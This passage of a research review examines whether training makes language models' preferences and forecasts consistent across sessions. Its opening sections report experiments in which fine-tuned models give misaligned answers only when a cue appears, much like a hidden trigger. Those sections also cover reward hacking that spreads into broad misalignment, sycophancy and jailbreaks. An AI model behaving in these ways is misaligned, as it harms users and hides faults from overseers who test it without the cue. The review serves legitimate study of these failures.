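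In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions mentioned the sea or fishing, it gave misaligned answers to three selected questions at rates from 1.4% to 8.7%. These answers were not about recipes, so the model had learned a general lesson about how to behave, but applied it only when a question was related to the topic of the harmful examples.

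The other main experiments used insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Dubiński and colleagues' cue was an added instruction to format the answer as code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o, averaged over the eight questions and three training runs.

| Training data | Standard questions | With the coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
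| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 chats | Near zero | 0.41% |

GPT-4o trained only on insecure code also misbehaves in ordinary conversation. When chat made up 10% of the training data, this almost disappeared, but a quarter of the answers to prompts with the coding cue were still misaligned. A likely explanation is that pure insecure code provides no contrasting examples, so nothing in the training limits the bad behavior to code. Once the data include chat, the format of the input predicts which kind of answer is correct, and the network can learn both. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased the average rate of misaligned answers to prompts with the cue by less than three percentage points. With GPT-4.1 the rate rose more, from 31.2% to 43.3%.

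Chat training after the insecure code also corrected most of the misalignment that appeared with the cue. The misalignment rate with the cue was 0.41%, ten times the rate on standard questions but far below the 25.0% in the 90% mixture. The remaining misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions. Nothing in the later chats rewarded insecure code, so good behavior could generalize freely, whereas each new coding example in the mixed data reinforced the exception. This difference also suggests that training order matters, contrary to the assumption behind Qiu and colleagues' proofs.

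A model can respond to a cue's wording rather than its meaning. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. They tried to contain the resulting Hitler persona by adding a training instruction that explained such answers as role-play. Models trained without this instruction claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with it rarely or never did so when tested without the instruction, but did so almost every time when tested with it. Some also did so when given an instruction that shared many of the same words but had the opposite meaning. The results varied greatly between training runs, and with a different training instruction, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

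These experiments all used supervised training on fixed answers, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 or by another model. With the exact instruction used in training, GPT-4.1's misalignment rate was about 12% after training on its own answers and 22% after training on the other model's. With similar or opposite instructions, it showed no misalignment after training on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it does not reliably prevent a model from tying what it learns to a cue.

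Experiments in reinforcement learning have produced similar evidence. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of Anthropic's own training tasks became broadly misaligned. Further training on human feedback then corrected a model's behavior in chat but not in agentic tasks, where a model takes a series of actions on its own. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, studied the effect with other training tasks. Their evidence on remedies is weaker. One of the three researchers agreed, in reply to a reader, that low misalignment rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from the experiments with added instructions.

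### Preferences that depend on context

If preferences behave like these lessons, a correction to one choice should carry over to episodes that look alike to the network, but it may not carry over to episodes with a cue that predicted a different reward in training. Suppose a company trains an assistant to choose between software plans, and the graders value low cost in coding sessions and speed in customer chats. The assistant can earn full reward by ranking the cheap plan first in coding sessions and the fast plan first in customer chats. A user who moves between the two settings could then pay to switch from the cheap plan to the fast one and back, and the assistant would lose no reward in either episode.

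Correcting the network's choices in chats might not change its choices in coding sessions while those sessions still reward the other ranking. The correction should be more likely to carry over if the coding sessions no longer score the choice of plan. It did carry over when chat training followed training on insecure code, but a little of the earlier behavior remained, which is a reason to test the coding sessions separately.

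A network can also use cues to distinguish choices within a single format, because a question that names two options identifies the pair. When graders reward a cycle, the network can therefore learn a separate answer for each pair, as in the earlier table. Such a table takes a long description when there are many options, but adding an exception for one pair to a ranking lengthens the description very little. When there is no such exception to learn, values can carry over to unfamiliar choices, as they did in Brown and Young's maze agents.

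Applying these results to preferences is an inference, because the misalignment studies measured conduct, not rankings of options. A judge can call a single answer harmful without seeing any other, so a general shift toward better behavior can reduce the misalignment rate everywhere. A preference cycle can be broken by reversing one of its choices, but a general lesson such as "be more helpful" doesn't determine which one.

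## Training experiments on whether consistency spreads

Other experiments measure consistency directly, before and after training, on questions or phrasings that the training left out. Most study probabilities rather than preferences, because researchers can score a contradiction between two probabilities without knowing which one is right. If a model becomes more consistent on questions it never saw in training, the improvement must have spread through the shared weights. This is evidence that consistency can develop without being explicitly rewarded, provided the reward scored each question separately. If the training also penalized disagreement between answers, the result shows only that consistency learned on some questions can generalize to others.

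### Forecasts rewarded one question at a time

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights to forecast world events. They generated about 52,000 open-ended questions from news articles, most with a name or a place as the answer, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. For each open-ended question, the model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. The reward is 1 + 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p + 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. The yes-or-no questions use the ordinary Brier score, and no term in the reward for either type compares two questions.

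Chandak and colleagues then tested the model on questions about events up to 2028, from a collection that Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The collection groups questions whose probabilities must obey a rule. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and the probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one. Paleka and colleagues score a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker who adjusts prices after each trade. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, this score is about 0.01, while the arbitrage profit per unit staked is 0.05.

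| Rule | Violation before training | Violation after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events together are no likelier than either one | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| An event is no likelier than its consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
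| Average of all ten rules | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The main text reports larger improvements, of 44% on this measure and 19% on a second one that expresses violations in standard deviations. But the detailed results in the appendix average 15% and 4%. The overall gain is therefore modest, and it is uncertain because these results come from one trained model and have no margins of error. The nine violation scores other than negation fell by 25% on average.

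Better accuracy alone could explain this gain. If each forecast equals the right probability plus an error, smaller errors tend to produce smaller violations, because the right probabilities obey every rule. This would happen even in a model that has learned nothing about how the questions relate. This explanation is compatible with coherence pressure, because a proper scoring rule penalizes incoherent forecasts only for being inaccurate. But consistency gained this way should extend only as far as the accuracy does.

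Paleka and colleagues had compared accuracy and consistency across existing models, using two sets of questions with known outcomes. Models with worse Brier scores tended to have larger average violations, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 on the two sets. The correlations were 0.68 and 0.54 for the rule about two events together, but 0.60 and −0.36 for negation. This roughly matches the training results, where the rule about two events together improved most and negation got worse. The rule for conditional probabilities fits less well, because its correlations were among the strongest (0.92 and 0.71) but it improved by only 15% in training. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few models, and that better models may simply be better at both forecasting and logic.

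Negation consistency might have gotten worse because the model learned to state low probabilities on open-ended questions. In a smaller run, Chandak and colleagues found that the model answered only 22% of these questions correctly even after training, so a well-calibrated model should usually state a low probability. If the model carried this habit over to yes-or-no questions, it would give too little probability to both an event and its negation, although its answers to paraphrases could still agree. Chandak and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the two probabilities in pairs that break the negation rule should mostly add up to less than 1.

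The training algorithm can also change how confident a model becomes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion weights using a Brier reward for each question. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% when they stopped dividing each question's rewards by their standard deviation, a change that Chandak and colleagues also made. This matters for measuring consistency because small disagreements add more to the violation score when forecasts are near 0 or 1.

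### A penalty on contradictory answers

Dragonevskiy added a term that compares answers. His preprint reports five experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. He calls them pre-registered, but he kept the dated criteria in his own files rather than in a public registry. Other researchers have not replicated the results yet. The results need more caution than his theorem because readers can't check them with simple arithmetic.

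The first experiment measured incoherence in the models before Dragonevskiy trained them. He had planned to stop if every model's median arbitrage profit within a single question format was below 0.05, and the highest was 0.024. He then found larger conflicts between formats. When he asked about the same claim as a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question, the average profit was 0.15 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.064 for the largest. He wrote new criteria and designed the training experiments around conflicts between formats and between a claim and its negation.

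Dragonevskiy trained a control group of models only on facts, with a loss for each answer. He trained a second group the same way but added a penalty equal to the largest profit an opponent could make by betting on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two formats. For one claim in two formats, that profit is half the difference between the two probabilities. He tested both groups on claims he had left out of training and on logical patterns the penalty did not cover.

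In the second experiment, with four runs of the 1.5-billion-weight model, the penalty reduced the median profit on negation to 0.003, compared with 0.331 in the control group. But two of the four runs collapsed, and their accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that a model can collapse either by giving every claim a probability of 0.5 or by giving extreme probabilities that agree with one another but have little connection to the truth. The penalty alone allows both, because it measures only agreement.

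For the third experiment, he added a Brier score on the claims whose truth he knew, including their negations. In the fifth, he repeated this training without the opponent's penalty, to separate the effects of the two terms. The table gives the average over ten runs for the groups he trained.

| Training | Profit on claim and negation | Profit across two formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
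| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier score and penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Training on facts alone raised accuracy on new facts from 55% to 83%, but the models did not become more consistent. Their profit on transitivity, which tests whether a model's comparisons fit one order, rose from 0.0036 to 0.020. This weakens the explanation that better accuracy made the forecasting model more consistent, though the two experiments differ in several ways, including their training methods. Dragonevskiy used supervised training on short answers, while Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model that reasons before it answers.

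Training with the Brier score gave mixed evidence on whether scoring answers separately can make them consistent. It cut the profit on negation by more than half, though no term compared the two answers. This is what one would expect if the model learned from many examples that a claim and its negation receive opposite scores. But it did not reduce the conflict between formats on new claims, which fell only when Dragonevskiy added the penalty. The penalty did not reduce accuracy, which averaged 85%.

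### How far the penalty's effect spread

The penalty improved some patterns that it never covered. In the third experiment, the average profit on transitivity fell to 0.0015 with the penalty, below both the untrained model and the control group, and this happened in all ten runs. These questions used relations from the training data, such as "older than", in longer combinations. The untrained models were already close to consistent on them, so there was little room for improvement. In the second experiment, the penalty prevented the control group's decline on the rule for two events together, but did not improve on the untrained model. Dragonevskiy concludes that the effect depends more on the vocabulary of the training data than on the logical pattern.

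Dragonevskiy repeated the main experiment on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another developer, with six runs per group. In training, Russian negations used the equivalent of "it is not the case that". When he tested the equivalent of "it is false that", which was absent from training, the median profit was 0.0052 with the penalty and 0.126 without it. With the trained wording, the penalized models had a profit of less than 0.00001. Most of the effect therefore carried over to the new wording, but some of it depended on the words used in training. Most of the test questions came from the same templates as the training questions, and he did not test ordinary text.

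The fourth experiment tested a larger model and an opponent that had to learn which bets to make. In the 7-billion-weight model, negation profit fell from 0.118 to 0.000 and profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, but one of the four runs collapsed to 51% accuracy on facts. Four later runs with a smaller penalty or more weight on the Brier score did not collapse, which suggests that the settings need adjusting for each model size. On the smallest model, Dragonevskiy replaced the ideal opponent with a small network that chose among four valid bets and four invalid ones. This opponent learned to place 75% of its stakes on the valid bets, and the model trained against it became about as consistent as with the ideal opponent.

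Overconfidence complicates the comparison between models of different sizes. Dragonevskiy measured how far each probability was from a coin flip, on a scale from 0 at 50% to 1 at complete certainty. The untrained 7-billion-weight model scored close to 1 on most questions, although many of them concerned invented people and objects it had no evidence about. A model that gives a claim 99% and its negation 1% looks consistent even if it has no evidence for either. The 7-billion-weight model's near-zero incoherence within a format therefore partly reflects unjustified confidence.

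But certainty does not make a model consistent across questions. The same model's median profit was 0.43 when comparing the heights of mountains and 0.48 when comparing the lengths of rivers. The maximum is 0.5, which requires the model to be completely certain of two contradictory answers. SmolLM3-3B, from another developer, was much more confident about real facts than about invented ones, so not all the models he tested were overconfident in this way.

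### Training a model to ignore wording and pressure

Irrelevant details can also make a model contradict itself. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that these details can increase the incoherence of forecasts about stock returns by an order of magnitude. *Consistency training* aims to make a model respond the same way with and without such details. Researchers have used it mainly against sycophancy, in which a model adopts the user's opinion, and jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text that gets the model to comply.

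Chua and colleagues introduced *bias-augmented consistency training* in 2024. The method records the model's answer to a plain prompt, then trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that they like answer A when A is wrong. Each update uses one prompt, but its target comes from the model's answer to another, so the method compares contexts.

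Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested this method alongside *activation consistency training*, which trains the model's internal activations to match across the two prompts. For sycophancy, they trained on three collections of questions and tested on MMLU, a separate set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Both methods made models more resistant to wrong suggestions, and neither reduced accuracy on the plain questions. In Gemma 2 2B, activation training raised the share of answers that avoided the suggestion from 49% to 64%. The resistance therefore extended to new questions, but training and testing used the same kind of cue.

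A stricter test uses kinds of cue that were left out of training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does this in a comparison of four methods on five models. A model that has only learned to ignore phrases such as "I like answer A" should do well on new questions with those phrases but may still follow an unfamiliar hint.

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues trained models on harmful requests that the models refused when asked plainly but answered inside a jailbreak. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, bias-augmented training lowered the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. The tests mixed jailbreaks from training with new ones, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect on new jailbreaks. The trained model also refused many more harmless requests that looked harmful. Because every target answer in the training data was a refusal, the experiment can't distinguish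 learning to be consistent from learning to refuse more often in general.

The two methods also changed the models in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, training on matching answers moved the internal activations for plain and altered prompts further apart. A model can thus learn to give the same answer to both prompts without processing them more similarly. If it computes the answer differently for each prompt, its agreement on one kind of question may not reliably predict its agreement on others.

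Consistency training can also make a model worse. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods can make a model consistently unsafe if its plain answers are unsafe, and they removed such examples from the data. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites work by Africa and Mani showing that consistency training can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes another method, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model's stated rules match its behavior. The model states a rule about how it acts in response to one prompt, and another prompt tests how it acts. The reward is high when the rule correctly predicts the behavior. Because the reward depends on both answers together, it can favor agreement itself, which a sum of separate rewards cannot do. If the rule predicts a refusal but the model complies, training can change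 either the rule or the behavior, and the reward does not determine which should change.

### Correcting one rule at a time

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make forecasts consistent without training. Their program asks a model about an event and related events, then replaces the forecast for the first event with one from a consistent set of forecasts. For an event and its negation, the new odds of the event are the geometric mean of the odds implied by the model's two answers. The program can repeat the correction, using the corrected forecasts as inputs. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini after four rounds. The expected-evidence rule requires the probability of an event to equal the average of its probabilities if a second event does or doesn't happen, weighted by how likely each case is.

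| Rule corrected | Violation of that rule | Average violation of ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting negation almost removed that inconsistency but made the forecasts less consistent overall. For example, suppose a model gives 30% for rain on Saturday and 75% for no rain on Saturday. It also gives 20% for rain on both Saturday and Sunday, and 60% for at least one dry day. The 30% and 20% obey the rule that rain on both days can't be likelier than rain on Saturday. Correcting for negation changes them to 27% and 29%, which breaks the rule.

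Paleka and colleagues conclude that correcting forecasts to satisfy one rule does not reliably improve consistency with the others or the accuracy of the forecasts. But when they corrected for expected evidence, the average violation fell for all ten rules, possibly because this correction uses forecasts about other events, which may contain useful information. Overall consistency improved in the two cases where accuracy also improved, and worsened in the one where accuracy declined. This again fits the accuracy explanation, although it comes from only three types of correction to one model.

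These corrections don't change the model's weights, so they provide no evidence about gradient coupling, but they do show that removing one kind of contradiction can create others. Training on a single rule carries the same risk, and Paleka and colleagues suggest sampling from many rules if developers use their scores in training. They point out that a model could pass the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence by answering 50% to everything, which is one of the ways Dragonevskiy's runs collapsed.

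Dragonevskiy also tried correcting an untrained model's forecasts. Making the forecasts for a claim and its negation consistent raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, but making the forecasts for two paraphrases agree lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%. If one of two conflicting answers is better, a compromise between them can lose information. To address this, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses the model's written reasoning as well as its probabilities to reconcile a group of related forecasts, and reports that both consistency and accuracy improved.

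### How far beliefs can stand in for preferences

Forecasts can be checked against facts, while preferences may have no such external standard. Rewarding accuracy pushes all forecasts about an event toward the same facts, much as a reward with fixed values pushes choices toward one ranking. But when options earn the same reward, like the three software plans that all met the company's requirements, no choice among them is more accurate than another. The improvement Chandak and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that training would remove a cycle among those plans.

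The experiments with a penalty on contradictions may be more informative about such cases, because the penalty doesn't depend on which answer is right. A developer could apply a similar penalty to choices that form a cycle. The collapsed runs suggest that a model could then avoid cycles by becoming indifferent between all options, or by adopting a consistent ranking unrelated to what its users want. Dragonevskiy prevented most of the collapses by also scoring claims against known facts, but there may be no such facts for a choice between equally good options.

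A model can be consistent under changed wording without having a ranking. It could choose A over B, B over C and C over A in every format, whatever the user suggests, and pass every test of consistency training with a cycle rate of 100%. Dragonevskiy's test of transitivity is closer to the question because it checks whether several comparisons fit one order. However, a model can learn the correct order for "older than" from facts, and there may be no such order for "better than".

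Paleka and colleagues suggest extending their checks to intransitive preferences, which a trader could exploit in a similar way. None of the experiments in this section trained a model on money pumps within episodes and then tested its choices in separate ones, so they can't show whether a model that had lost reward to a money pump would change its ranking or learn a history rule.

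## How consistent current models are across separate sessions

Anyone who can query a finished model can measure its incoherence across episodes. A fresh session works like a new training episode because the model sees only the current question. If one session contained all three questions about A, B and C, the model could read its first two answers and choose a third consistent with them, much as a history rule avoids a loss without changing the ranking.

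Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of 14 ranges. When each question had its own session, the arbitrage profit available from inconsistencies among the probabilities averaged 0.002 per unit staked. When all 14 questions were in a single prompt, the profit fell almost to what rounding alone would produce. Random sampling explains little of the difference, since 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from how the same weights responded to different questions in isolation.

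### Surveys that find consistent rankings

The best-known claim that models have consistent preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025). According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), the study asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510 in 30 categories, and represented the choices with a utility function. *Utility Engineering* reported that the preferences were stable and transitive, and that larger and more capable models were more coherent. The forced-choice prompts that Ajayi and colleagues reused from the study each contain one pair, which suggests that the original choices were also independent of one another.

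*AI Revealed Preferences* retested the claim on 20 models from ten providers and required each model to carry out the task it chose. In the main test, a model saw two questions and answered the one it preferred. The 200 questions were split into 20 groups of ten, and each model chose between every pair within each group, giving 900 pairs and 2,400 triples on which its choices could form a cycle. Each prompt contained one pair and no earlier choices, so the sessions appear to have been separate. Models with higher general capability tended to have lower cycle rates, with a correlation of −0.67.

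Part of this trend comes from models that favor an option because of its position. The correlation weakens to −0.60 across the 14 models that remain after excluding those that would pick one position at least 76% of the time when the options are equally attractive. The rank correlation for these 14 is −0.43, which could easily be due to chance. On a second set of choices, between professional tasks such as those of a lawyer or a real estate agent, the same exclusion leaves 13 models, with a correlation of −0.25, which is also compatible with no trend.

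More capable models also had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51 on the question pairs. Stronger preferences reduce the cycles caused by noise, even if the underlying ranking stays the same. If errors are independent, the earlier formula gives a cycle rate of 16% for a model that follows its ranking 80% of the time, and just under 5% for one that follows it 95% of the time. A lower rate benefits a user who trades with the model across sessions, whatever the cause, but it doesn't show that the model has resolved a conflict between its values.

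Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For models with public weights, they read the preference from a single pass through the network, so no earlier choice could affect it. The choices were transitive or very nearly so. However, moving an option to a different position could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly the model preferred one of those two over the other. These effects mostly changed the strength of a preference rather than its direction, and they altered choices only when two options were almost equally attractive.

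This is an easy test of transitivity because two numbers describe each option completely. A model that makes roughly the same trade-off between return and risk in every session will rank all the investments consistently. No similarly simple rule covers moral dilemmas or everyday requests.

Still, models can also rank options with a less obvious order. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. This corresponds to a cycle rate of about 5%, using the same conversion as for the maze agents. It is less clear here whether each choice was made in a separate session.

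### Graded statements

Ajayi and colleagues designed a test that a model can fail even if its choices contain no ordinary cycle. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used a language model to write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Another model checked that the order was clear. The tested model then chose between each version and the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair (ten in each order), with a separate call for every choice. If version 5 is better than version 4, it should be chosen over each unrelated statement at least as often as version 4 is. A model passes on a given statement if its rate of choosing the graded version never falls as the versions become more desirable.

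When choosing directly between two versions of the same statement, the models picked the better one 97% of the time on average. They did much worse on the indirect test, with pass rates from 10.1% to 80.1% across 16 model configurations. The table gives the pass rates for models tested with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
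| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The full GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller Mini version in both settings, so these results do not support the claim that coherence grows with scale. Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5, and helped the smallest model most.

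The pass rate is an imperfect measure, though. A fall of a single choice in 20 between neighboring versions counts as a failure, while a model that ignores the differences between versions passes automatically. For example, a model that never chooses any of the seven versions over an unrelated statement passes because its rate of choosing them stays at zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices changed little from version to version. With reasoning, it showed a reliable trend across the seven versions in only 58% of tests, the lowest share of any configuration. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed such a trend in 86% of tests but passed only a quarter of them. Across all 16 configurations, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.5, so a high pass rate partly reflects insensitivity to the differences between versions.

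Ajayi and colleagues also report that models were least consistent about religion and personal freedom and most consistent in the life-and-species category. They suggest that the models reproduce moral disagreements in their training text. These three categories contain only one, three and four of the 100 statements, which is too few to establish this.

### Moral choices and the order of options

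*Do large language models rank moral values?* asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations represented seven principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty. Each pair had its own prompt, and the researchers read the probabilities of the two answers from the model's first token, so neither an earlier answer nor random sampling could affect the result. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gives 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

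In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the more likely answer on every pair. Random choices would fit a ranking only about 0.24% of the time (5,040 of 2,097,152 possible patterns). But only eight sets met the stricter standard of a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2.

Many of the rankings also depended on which violation came first in the prompt. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed the ranking or the conflicts that prevented a ranking. In one set, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven before the reversal and the second least bad after it.

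Position bias can create a false ranking as well as a false cycle. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If the questions are "A or B", "A or C" and "B or C", it will appear to rank A over B over C. If the tester reverses each question, it will appear to rank C over B over A. Grok's ranking changed in roughly this way, so some of the 36 rankings may reflect the order of the descriptions more than their content.

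Averaging can hide a model's inconsistency. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had a complete ranking, and all four judged violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. The models may have had good reasons to rank the principles differently at different levels of severity, because the descriptions differed too, but they had no such reason when only the order changed. A survey that averages over both orders removes position bias from its estimate of the model's values, but it makes the answer in a particular session look more predictable than it is.

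### One ranking or several

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes that a model has several internally consistent rankings and that different answers draw on different rankings. The study tested seven open-weight models on four topics with 50 items each: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. It sampled each prompt repeatedly, apparently in separate sessions, and varied the wording and the order of the options. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations of the rule for random error mentioned earlier remained in every case even when the wording and order were fixed.

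A statistical model with up to five rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. Some of these rankings conflicted on plain facts. In the best-fitting mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver is the third-largest of the 50 cities in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, but the 41st-largest in the ranking with the most weight. If a language model really worked this way, each answer would fit some consistent ranking, and the conflict would appear only when someone compared sessions.

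The moral test gives less support to this idea. Only 13 of its 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings, while 36 fitted a single ranking by majority. Fitting a mixture is sometimes the stricter requirement. If a model always chooses A over B and B over C, every ranking in the mixture must put A above C, so the model must also always choose A over C. A model that chooses A over C only half the time fits no mixture, although its choices do not contradict the ranking A, B, C by majority.

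The two findings are compatible. Several rankings predict choices better than a single ranking does, but they rarely fit the probabilities exactly. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* claims only that models behave as if they had several rankings, and neither finding shows that a network stores separate rankings.

### Forecasts and irrelevant details

Andrews and Sarkar provide the clearest measurements across separate sessions, because they asked each question in their main test in its own independent session and knew exactly how the 14 events were related. They tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date. The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges of returns, but gave the combined range 81.67% instead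 of their sum, 78.33%. An opponent could make a sure profit of 0.011 per unit staked by betting on all three.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, even though the others included much newer and more capable ones, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their detailed experiments because it had been unusually coherent in earlier tests on other data. Its low score shows how well a model can do on this task but isn't typical.

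Adding a note such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made even this model's forecasts significantly less coherent. One of the largest effects came from a note in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but guessed a probability of around 70%. Such a note could cause a contradiction by pulling the model's stated probabilities toward 70%. If it moved each one a tenth of the way, the probabilities of an event and its negation would add up to 1.04 instead of 1, which gives an arbitrage profit of 0.02, ten times the model's normal average.

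The note was the same in every session, so differences in the information the model received did not cause the contradictions. In ordinary use, each session contains different irrelevant details, which could produce further conflicts. The forecasts became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when it instead contained instructions to count the returns and start from those frequencies. The model then had to repeat the calculation in each session, and perhaps it did not always reach the same result.

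### Rankings that do not affect other tasks

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the preferences models express in a choice also affect the quality of their work. They had the seven models write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. In each pair of texts, one was written for an outcome near the top of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome near the bottom. Three language models, which were not shown the promised outcomes, then judged which text was better.

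The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Adding a direct appeal for effort produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done better. They also responded to some consequences. When the sponsor would fund something generally harmful, their text won only 40.5% of comparisons with text from a prompt that promised no outcome.

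This result is not a money pump. A model can prefer one outcome to another without working harder for it, and it may not treat a sponsor's promise in a prompt as real. But if a single value scale governed all of the model's behavior, it should have had some effect on the writing, unless the model disregarded the promise. The result fits the earlier evidence that a network can tie what it has learned to a context cue, which here may be the format of a question offering a choice between two outcomes.

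### Why the tests disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between the direction of a preference and its strength. Suppose A+ is an improved version of A, X is an unrelated option, and a model chooses A+ over A in 99% of sessions, A over X in 90% and A+ over X in 80%. Its majority choices fit the ranking A+, A, X, so a test based on majority answers finds no cycle. But improving A has made the model less likely to choose it over X. The model therefore fails the test with graded statements. It also violates the rule for random error, which requires it to choose A+ over X at least 99% of the time.

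Asking each question only once would produce a cycle in 18% of cases, compared with about 1% if the model chose A+ over X 99% of the time. A model's majority choices can therefore form a perfectly consistent ranking even when its individual answers often contradict each other across sessions.

The results also depend on which options are compared. Cycles are rare when most options differ greatly in value, because a small change in a preference seldom reverses a choice. The graded statements include neighboring versions that differ only slightly, and the moral test groups violations of similar severity, so both involve more choices between nearly equal options. Current models therefore tend to choose consistently when options differ greatly, but the strength of their preferences and their choices between similar options shift with wording, order and irrelevant details.

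Training could produce this pattern, because rewards with fixed values and proper scoring rules both penalize large mistakes more than small ones. But any system that estimates values with some error would show the same pattern.

### What the surveys cannot show

Models could have learned consistent preferences from human text before any reinforcement learning. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the 20 models ranked categories of questions similarly, and the median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79. Companies with different reward schemes are unlikely to have produced such similar rankings independently, but their models all learned from largely similar text. The models also almost always preferred questions that led to the kind of text they write when free to choose a topic, even over practical questions from real users, and this preference has no obvious connection to the rewards.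 However, the companies also use similar methods after pretraining, and the study included no pretrained base models, so it could not separate the two explanations.

General accuracy is another possible cause. Andrews and Sarkar found that models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. As with the trained forecasting model, smaller errors alone could explain smaller contradictions. Similarly, a model that interprets two task descriptions more accurately should be more likely to apply the same preference to both.

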